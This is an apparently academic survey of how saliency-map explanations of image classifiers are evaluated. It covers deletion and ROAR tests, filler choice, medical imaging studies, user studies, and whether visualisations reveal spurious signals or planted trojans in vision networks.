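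An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. The same map can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a classifier might give "goose" a score of 0.9 whenever either the beak or the neck is visible, and a map might highlight only the beak. Restoring the beak immediately raises the score to 0.9, but removing it changes nothing because the neck is still visible. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such conflicts to an ambiguity in the explanation. People can read a highlighted region as enough for the prediction or as something the prediction depends on. Measures based on these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

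The area also depends on the starting score. If every score in the goose example were half as high, the area would be 0.20, but the map would be no better. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only images with similar starting scores. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which uses both tests on a model that handles images and text, instead rescales the scores, using the original image and a blank one as reference points.

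### Retraining after removal

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means overwriting it with a filler such as black, grey or random noise. The altered image is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall even if the overwritten pixels were unimportant.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, so the original network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

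They designed their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), to avoid this problem. They make a saliency map for every training and test image, overwrite the highest-ranked pixels, and train a new network from scratch on the damaged images. If the maps ranked the informative pixels highest, the new network should do badly.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three collections of photographs, and SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

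However, a map can get a good ROAR score without being faithful to the original network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with two-pixel images. The label always equals the first pixel, and the second is irrelevant. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets the best possible score, whatever the network uses, because removing that pixel destroys all information about the label.

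Song and colleagues also found that blurring a map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though blurring can't add information about the network. The shape of the removed area seems to matter. On bird photographs, removing a random rectangle that covered half the image reduced accuracy to 28%, while removing half the pixels at random left it at 71%. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so some of those methods' advantage may come from the shape of what they remove. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, a bird-shaped hole could reveal the correct label.

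ROAR is particularly unsuitable for finding rare faults because it replaces the weights that contain them. If an attacker planted a trojan in the original network and the trigger isn't in the researchers' training images, the new network won't have the trojan.

### The choice of filler

Without retraining, the result of a deletion test depends on the filler. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran deletion tests on more than 15 saliency methods with 11 fillers, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fillers that a developer could choose a filler to favour a particular method.

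This happens even with a linear model. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂

at the input (0.2, 0.9). With zero as the filler, removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.6 and removing x₂ lowers it by 0.9, so x₂ should come first. Gradient times input gives this order. But if the filler adds random noise to the existing value, the same amount of noise changes the output three times as much through x₁ as through x₂. The plain gradient puts x₁ first. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal for linear models with the zero filler, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal with the noise filler.

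Insertion gave much more stable rankings, but probably for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how strange each altered image was by the distance between its activations and those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from very strange images, because the test starts with nothing but filler. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. Methods did well on insertion if they quickly brought the image's activations close to those of training images.

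A good filler should remove information without making the image strange, but the existing fillers that removed more information also produced stranger images. An image generator can fill the gap with a plausible background, but this can make a correct map fail the test. If a classifier relies on snow, as in the wolf and husky experiment, a correct map ranks the snow first. The test removes the snow, the generator paints more snow in the gap, and the classifier's score barely changes.

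Picard and colleagues propose a separate filler for each network. They use MACO, the feature visualisation method, to synthesise an image that produces activations as close to zero as possible just before the final layer. This filler achieved a better balance than the others. It also looked very different from one network to another, so an image that looks blank to a person may still activate a network.

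### Seven methods on breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much these choices matter in a medical setting. The study used 1,022 MRI samples from the public ODELIA collection, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The researchers trained a transformer on 792 samples and tested it on 116, with no patient in both groups. The network processes each slice separately, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction.

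The network classified 57% of the test samples correctly and detected 53% of the malignant ones. A faithful map should reflect a weak network as accurately as a strong one, so the network's poor performance does not invalidate the test. However, the best methods for this network may not be the best for others.

The researchers compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce a single map for each scan, regardless of class. The other five, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout, use gradients to make a separate map for each class. The researchers removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the network's confidence after each step.

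They tried four ways of removing a patch. Three overwrote it with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and the black and white were more extreme than any value in the real test scans. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations, so it needs no filler. These are the deletion areas for four of the methods and a random ranking, where lower is better:

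| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the black filler, none of the four methods scored much better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. With attention masking, all four clearly beat the random ranking. The black patches probably disrupted the network so badly that the order of removal hardly mattered.

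The comparison between types of method also depended on how the researchers made Grad-CAM's maps. Making them for the predicted class gave Grad-CAM an advantage. With attention masking, its deletion area was then 0.336, much better than last-layer attention's 0.407. When the researchers instead averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its area rose to 0.475, which was worse than last-layer attention's.

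Other choices made less difference. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM tied on the full deletion test. Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly better over the first 30% of removals, and Grad-CAM was slightly better on insertion, but the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases, so the study doesn't establish which is better. Both beat the other class-specific methods on the full deletion test with attention masking.

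### Agreement with a doctor's outline

Many medical studies instead check whether the bright part of the map falls inside a doctor's outline of the disease. This measures localisation rather than faithfulness. A faithful map scores badly if the network relies on the area around the disease. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also points out that an unfaithful map can score well if it happens to cover the target.

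In the breast study, most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their deletion scores differed substantially. A doctor who checked only whether the lesion was highlighted would have missed those differences.

When a map looks wrong, people can't confidently tell whether the map or the network is at fault, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations.

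The same ambiguity affects a comparison of seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference, and three others outlined them independently as a human benchmark. All seven methods located the findings less accurately than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was 24% below the human benchmark, and 76% below for lung lesions. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest to locate.

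The network could classify a finding well even when the Grad-CAM map located it poorly. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.969, but the overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the reference outline was only 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network might have used only part of each device, or Grad-CAM's coarse map might have failed to show what it used, and we can't tell which from the overlap score.

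Larger networks don't reliably do better. Cedro and Chlebus tested networks with 7 million to 303 million weights, using five saliency methods on three sets of images. The largest network had the best localisation score in only 11 of 90 statistical comparisons between networks of different sizes. There was no significant difference in 48, and a smaller network did at least as well as the largest in the other 31.

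Cedro and Chlebus's networks reached an AUC of up to 0.87 on X-rays of collapsed lungs, but localisation was close to zero. One measure was the share of a saliency map's brightest pixels that fell inside the doctor's outline, using as many pixels as the outline contained. The highest average for any network and method was 0.033. The outlines covered only 1.4% of the image on average, so random pixels would score about 0.014. They acknowledge that such small targets make the measure very sensitive to slight errors. But a network that relied on chest drains, like the one in the earlier X-ray example, could also score near zero even if its maps were perfectly faithful.

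### Why a good average is not enough

All of these scores are averages over test images. Most faithfulness measures also average over the altered versions of each image, as Shanklin and colleagues show. A method can therefore have an excellent score even if its maps are completely wrong on a few images.

With attention masking, Grad-CAM's average deletion area on the breast scans was 0.336, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02. If one more of the 116 test scans had a useless map, with an area of 0.9 instead of 0.336, a simple average would rise by 0.005. With 10,000 test scans, it would rise by less than 0.0001. But that scan might be the only one with the unusual feature that causes a dangerous mistake.

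Reporting the worst score in the test set as well as the average would help only if the set contained the feature. Even a perfect score on every image would not rule out a hidden fault. For example, the two-input network from earlier behaves normally until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.9. At the ordinary input (0.5, 0.2), setting x₁ to zero removes the whole output and setting x₂ to zero changes nothing, as the map predicts. Deletion only removes features from the image, so it can't show what would happen if someone added a sticker.

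### Searching for the worst map

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured the worst case instead of the average. For a given image, it searched for an almost identical one that got the same answer from the classifier but had the most different map. The search used a genetic algorithm, which creates 1,000 slightly altered copies of the image, favours those with the most different maps, combines and randomly changes them, and repeats the process 500 times.

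They tried this on a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The most different maps they found had an average correlation of 0.02 with the originals, so an imperceptible change to a photograph could produce an almost unrelated map without changing the network's answer.

They also searched for the opposite problem, a tiny change that makes the classifier wrong but leaves the map looking much the same. For the CIFAR-10 network, the most similar maps they found had an average correlation of 0.85 with the originals, so a person looking at one would see little sign of the mistake.

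Random testing would rarely find these cases. To estimate how rare they are, Huang and colleagues used subset simulation, which breaks a rare event F into a series of less rare ones. Each event in the series F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ includes the next, and the last one is F itself:

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

The events might be the correlation between the maps falling below 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4. If F₁ always happens and each of five further events has a 10% chance given the one before, F has a probability of one in 100,000, but the computer only has to estimate probabilities of 10%. In one test on handwritten digits, misleading maps occurred about once in 200,000 altered images. Subset simulation needed 15,000 samples to estimate this rate, while random sampling would have needed 11.3 million for the same precision.

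For the CIFAR-10 network, typically only about one in 120 million nearby images was still classified correctly but had a map with a correlation below 0.4. Such an image is very unlikely to occur by chance, but the genetic algorithm could find one without access to the network's weights, and so could an attacker. Training the network to resist small changes in the image raised the worst-case correlation from 0.02 to 0.25 but made it less accurate.

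These scores measure whether the map is stable, not whether it is faithful. A method that always drew the same map would be perfectly stable, but a faithful map should change if the network starts using different evidence. The search also covers only tiny changes to images the researchers already have, which excludes stickers because they change some pixels far more than the search allows.

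## X-rays with a hospital tag: can users find a fault they do not expect?

In the horse example, researchers found the copyright tag while looking at maps of photographs that contained it. An engineer who checks a finished model may have no images with the trigger and no idea what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in image classifiers to test whether explanations would reveal them in this situation. They compared the explanations by computer and showed them to 200 people.

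### Models that follow the tag

The classifiers estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis in a knee X-ray, or named the breed of a dog. To plant a fault, Adebayo and colleagues added a spurious signal to the training images of one class. Such a signal predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

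They then checked that each model had learnt to rely on the signal. If j is the class that had the signal in training, then

spurious score = P(model answers j with the signal | model does not answer j without it)

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 clean hand X-rays as something other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 900 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the model's spurious score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. They did not study models in between, such as one with a score of 0.5 for the tag.

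The score does not depend on how common the tag is, so a model with a high score may still fail only rarely in use.

### Maps of tagged images

Adebayo and colleagues tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests, and treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They had three main measures:

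- The known-signal measure compares a faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares a faulty model's map of a clean image with a normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's map looks normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of the same tagged image. A high score is bad, because the normal model's map looks like the faulty one's.

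A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the faulty model. These are the ranges over the three tasks:

| Measure | Tag, three other methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three other methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown signal | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
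| False alarm | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not reported | not reported |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the randomisation tests, did best here. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so a user who saw a bright tag could not conclude that the model was relying on it. For dog breeds, the normal model's plain gradient map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag slightly better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71).

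The methods failed on background blur even when the image contained it. Blur is harder to show, because a saliency map marks places in the image. Even if the map highlighted the whole background, a user would not know whether the model was responding to the blur or to something else there.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the false-alarm problem more directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a pale watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In the second, half of each had it, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer predicted the label.

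The maps hardly reflected this difference. All five saliency methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, whichever version the network was trained on. Among networks trained on watermarked images, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61–70% of the variation in importance, while whether it had helped to predict the label explained only 2–3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

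Clark and colleagues suggest that the maps mainly reflect what stands out in the image, and they question whether the horse-tag maps revealed what the classifier had learnt. However, editing out the horse tag also changed the classifier's answer, and the deep network's maps did not highlight the tag. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which do not show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". Their results are still a good reason to test a bright patch by editing the image before trusting it.

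### Maps of clean images

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of a tag or stripe the user doesn't know about. By their own definition, this would require a high unknown-signal score. The score is fairly high for guided backpropagation, but the other three methods score only 0.32–0.42 for the tag, which is weak similarity or barely above it on their scale. The faulty models' maps of clean images looked quite different from the normal models' maps.

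This difference might have nothing to do with the fault. Two normal models that start training from different random weights can also produce different maps of the same image, and speckle lowers the similarity further. We therefore need to know how similar the maps of two normal models are. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind, which would give 10 pairs of normal models to compare with 25 pairs of one normal and one faulty model. If the normal pairs also scored about 0.37 on hand X-rays, the fault would have made no measurable difference, while a score of 0.8 would mean that it changed the maps a great deal. The paper doesn't report this comparison, so we can't tell from its scores whether the clean maps contain a warning.

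The conclusion may still be right for most users, who have no normally trained model for the same task to compare with their own. They would have to notice something odd in their own model's maps.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations often do contain information about an unknown signal. They objected that the original scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across different kinds of explanation. To illustrate this, they built ideal saliency maps, which highlight a stripe only if the model relies on it, and maps of pure noise. The unknown-signal measure barely distinguished the two, giving 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise.

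These scores are surprisingly high, since Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The scale of the maps may be the reason, because if all the values are tiny, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and any two maps score as similar. The original scores of 0.32–0.42 don't seem to have this problem, but they still need a baseline.

Cardozo and colleagues propose training a second classifier to look at an explanation and decide whether it came from a faulty or a normal model. The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen before. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their reasoning is that if the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

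loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of faulty models and those of normal models. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Because real classifiers were usually not good enough for this formula to hold, Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. The ideal maps scored 0.823 and the noise scored 0.512.

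For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. The second classifier learnt from explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30 of each. These are the scores for Integrated Gradients:

| Signal | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, clean images of unaffected classes | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, clean images of unaffected classes |
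|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The original study lacked this comparison. The models had different starting weights, so ordinary variation between them can't explain an accuracy near 100%. The fault had changed the maps of clean images, even those from classes unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues add that people would see no obvious sign of the fault in these maps.

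However, the second classifier had learnt from 70 models with exactly the same fault, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault could not provide. Training it on models that rely on a square and testing it on models that rely on a stripe would better test whether it can find an unknown signal. The researchers had also adjusted the signals to make the models rely on them as much as possible. A fault that involves only a few weights might leave a much weaker trace.

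### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't highlight pixels. Concept activation measures how strongly a class score depends on an idea that the user chooses, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". The user collects images that show the concept, runs them through the network, and records the activations h in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate these activations from those of other images. Its weights form the concept activation vector v, which points from images without the concept towards images with it. The sensitivity of the class score S to the concept is

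∂S/∂h · v

A positive result means that moving the activations towards the concept raises the score. Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept, and a radiologist marked the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones that doctors examine to estimate bone age.

When they tested the tag or the stripe as a concept, the method revealed that the faulty model relied on it. The method did not reveal the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the faulty and normal models. This suggests that a user has to think of the tag before this method can find it, although it doesn't prove there was no difference.

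The other method ranks the training images by their influence on the model's loss for one test image. For a training image xᵢ and a test image xₜ, the influence is

I(xₜ, xᵢ) = −∇ℓ(xₜ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and H is the table of its second derivatives. If the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images for the faulty model had tags too. But a common quality check for these rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image, also improved. A user who relied on that check would have more confidence in the faulty model.

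Tracing influence back to particular pixels in the training images may work better on clean test images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learnt a false connection between a red patch and the label "sheep" or "cow". It mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the patch, because it wasn't in the photograph. The new method found the most influential training image and highlighted the red patch in it. The example is promising, but it started from a known mistake, and the patch was in the training data.

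Users with many images can also summarise the maps instead of studying each one. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful regions and tabulates how much importance the maps give each kind of region. This method detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small share of the images, but it would not help with a tag that appeared in none of them.

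### Maps that look right

A user who doesn't know the signal can still check whether the map highlights a sensible part of the image. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether this check identifies models that will work on new data. In one experiment, networks had to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays taken from the front or the back. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test data most came from the other. An ordinary network learnt to use the view as a shortcut and had an AUC of 0.20 on the test data, much worse than guessing.

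Viviano and colleagues then tried several training methods that use doctors' outlines of the disease. GradMask penalises a network for large gradients outside the outline. ActDiff penalises it if shuffling the pixels outside the outline changes its internal activations. GradMask produced the best plain gradient maps, with an average overlap of 0.17 with the doctors' outlines, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. But its AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing. ActDiff had an AUC of 0.68 and an overlap of 0.08. Someone choosing between the GradMask and ActDiff networks by their maps would probably have picked GradMask, the worse classifier.

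A shortcut can be inside the diseased area. If X-rays from one view have a slightly different texture throughout, a network can identify the view from the lungs, and a map that highlights the lungs will look correct. In an artificial dataset where the shortcut was a small mark in the corner, better maps did go with better performance. Viviano and colleagues also caution that their medical datasets were fairly small and that the differences between training and test data were extreme.

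In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) looked for a similar warning in individual predictions. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both on X-rays from that hospital, another American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong. For each finding, the researchers measured how concentrated the saliency map was on the chest, adjusting for how much of the image the chest filled. A user could spot wrong findings if their maps tended to highlight areas outside the chest.

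At the original hospital, the concentration of the Grad-CAM map was almost useless for separating right findings from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. The model's own confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.660. In Hanoi, concentration was moderately useful for the convolutional network (0.618), but confidence was still better (0.685). An error detector that combined the two, with settings from the original hospital, did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone. More concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany mistakes at the original hospital, but less likely to in Hanoi.

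How much a map concentrates on the chest is only a crude measure of its plausibility. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a lung, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with radiologists. Still, the maps for wrong findings were usually as plausible by this measure as the maps for right ones.

### The study with 200 people

To find out what people can do with explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess the dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn explicitly about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept activation scores, ranked training examples, or only the model's predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely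 not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, normal model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept activation scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Concept activation succeeded here, but it can test for a tag only if someone has already suggested the tag as a concept.

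Some explanations helped a little even when users had no warning. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these results as statistically significant. However, 3 is the middle of the scale, so these users were hesitant about the model but didn't reject it. Ranked training examples lowered unwarned users' ratings of the normal model as well, which suggests that these users became more cautious in general, not that they could spot the fault.

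Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the faulty model scored 4 and the normal model 3. The explanations can't have caused this one-point difference, so other one-point differences may partly reflect chance or the particular predictions that people saw.

These results are much weaker than those of the wolf and husky experiment, where nearly all the students noticed the snow. But those students saw some obviously wrong predictions, and snow was a familiar part of the scene.

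### Other studies of users

Some later studies are more encouraging. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP, with non-experts. The better people understood the explanations of a biased model, the more bias they noticed and the less they trusted the model. Clear explanations can therefore help people notice a fault, at least a familiar one such as unfair treatment of a group.

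Extra information can mislead people. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 83 people in which padding explanations with information such as the model's accuracy statistics increased support for a discriminatory model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when they saw maps of what stood out in the image, made without using the classifier, than when they saw no maps. This is worrying because Clark and colleagues found that real saliency maps also tend to highlight whatever stands out.

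Doctors can have this problem too. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. That figure alone does not show that the explanations caused the misplaced trust.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps often made clinicians trust a model more, but the more rigorous studies rarely found that the maps improved diagnosis. For example, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of brain scans correctly on their own, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes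 doctors made after seeing them were wrong.

Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the model had got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make doctors question the model. One showed doctors similar cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis.

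## Twenty-four altered image classifiers: do visualisations tell them from normal ones?

Denain and Steinhardt also measured how much the visualisations of normal networks differ from each other, which the hospital-tag study did not report for its maps. They used 12 normally trained ImageNet classifiers as references, all with the same 50-layer convolutional design (ResNet-50), and compared them with 24 altered classifiers. They tested caricatures, the synthetic images that exaggerate a layer's response to one photograph, and four saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients.

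Researchers plant faults in a network so that they know what an explanation of it should reveal. Nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary network, so if its pictures look normal, researchers can't tell whether the pictures failed to show a fault or there was none to show.

### Stark and subtle alterations

Some of the alterations, such as shape bias, were stark, meaning they changed how the network handled almost any photograph. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, but a developer can train one to rely on outlines instead. A change this broad tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a standard test would already suggest that something was wrong.

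Subtle alterations matter only for some inputs:

- a trojan
- a spurious signal in the training images
- a class that the researchers left out of the training data
- blurred faces in the training photographs

Average accuracy is a poor way to detect such changes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with equal numbers of test images, so a network that misclassifies every image of one class loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Two normal training runs can easily differ by that much.

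### The anomaly score

The anomaly score compares the suspect network's picture of a photograph with the reference models' pictures of the same photograph:

score = (average distance from the suspect's picture to the reference pictures) / (average distance between the reference pictures)

Suppose there are three reference models, A, B and C. The distance between their pictures of a goose is 0.3 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C, for an average of 0.4. The suspect's picture is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 from theirs, for an average of 0.6. The suspect's score is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, while a typical normal network would score about 1.

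Dividing by the usual distance stops a method from doing well just because its pictures vary. A method that drew random noise could pass the randomisation test, but here its pictures for normal networks would differ from each other as much as from its picture for the suspect network, so every network would score about 1.

However, one photograph is not enough. If C were the suspect and A and B were the only reference models, C's average distance would be 0.45 and the usual distance 0.3, so C would also score 1.5, although it is normal.

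Denain and Steinhardt therefore used 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and counted an altered network as detected if its scores stood out from those of normal networks. Averaging over photographs removes much of the chance variation. If a normal network's scores vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the variations are independent, their average over 50 photographs has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an average of 1.2 would stand out clearly.

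Finding out how often a normal network is consistently unusual requires more reference models, not more photographs. With only 12 normal networks, a rule that flagged none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 22%, by the same 95% standard as in the earlier sampling examples.

### What the methods detected

The methods detected nearly all the stark alterations. Results for the subtle ones depended on the method and the fault:

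| Alteration | Flagged by caricatures | Flagged by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 100% | 17% |
| Spurious signal | 25% | 100% |
| Missing class | 0% | 0% |
| Blurred faces | 0% | 0% |

The other three saliency methods also missed every network with a missing class or blurred faces. These percentages come from small groups, since the 24 networks covered several alterations. A rate of 17%, for example, would correspond to one network in six.

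The caricature result for trojans is the most encouraging. The trojaned networks' caricatures differed from those of normal networks even though none of the 50 photographs contained the trigger. So a visualisation made from ordinary inputs can contain evidence of a fault that those inputs do not set off, as Cardozo and colleagues also found with their classifier of saliency maps.

But a high anomaly score shows only that a picture is unusual. The caricature may not contain anything that looks like the trigger. An auditor might learn that the network is odd without learning what sets off the fault or which answers to distrust.

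An auditor also wouldn't know in advance whether to look for a trojan or a spurious signal. Using both caricatures and Integrated Gradients would have caught every network with either fault, but each extra method adds false alarms. If five methods each flagged 5% of normal networks and their errors were independent, about 23% of normal networks would be flagged by at least one.

Of the two alterations that every method missed, the missing class is the more serious failure. Training on blurred faces may hardly change what a classifier does with most photographs, and if so, a faithful visualisation should hardly change either. But a network with a missing class can never give the right answer for that class. With 1,000 equally common classes, though, 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including one from the missing class.

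### Finding the inputs that cause the fault

In a second task, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether anomaly scores could pick out the inputs on which an altered network behaves differently. They gave the methods normal and abnormal images for each network. For a network with a trojan, the abnormal images contained the trigger. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

The saliency methods scored between 94 and 100 on trojan images. Integrated Gradients, which missed most trojan networks on ordinary photographs, recognised these images almost perfectly.

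Most other results were poor. Across all methods and alterations, 54% of the scores were between 40 and 60, and in those cases the pictures gave little or no help in finding the affected inputs.

Even a score of 94 may be too low for finding a rare trigger. If a method ranks the one trigger image in a collection above 94% of 10,000 ordinary images, an auditor working down the list would still look at about 600 ordinary images first. The trigger image also has to be in the collection, and the researchers could ensure that only because they knew the trigger.

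*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also tests saliency methods with planted trojans, using both visible and invisible triggers. It compares saliency maps of images with and without the trigger, so it measures how well a method explains a trojan that has already been triggered.

### Where the reference models come from

The detection test helps the auditor a great deal by providing 12 trusted networks trained for the same task. Many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and know little about the training, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a US intelligence agency's research programme. The programme's teams also looked for trojans directly in the weights, without making pictures. This worked best on smaller models when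 reference models were available, and much less well on large ones.

Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that their reference set is narrow and their test is easy. If the reference models are very alike, even a small difference stands out, including a harmless one. Suppose an auditor trains reference models from the same starting weights and their maps are 0.2 apart on average, while those of independently trained networks are 0.4 apart. A normal network from another company would then score 0.4/0.2 = 2.

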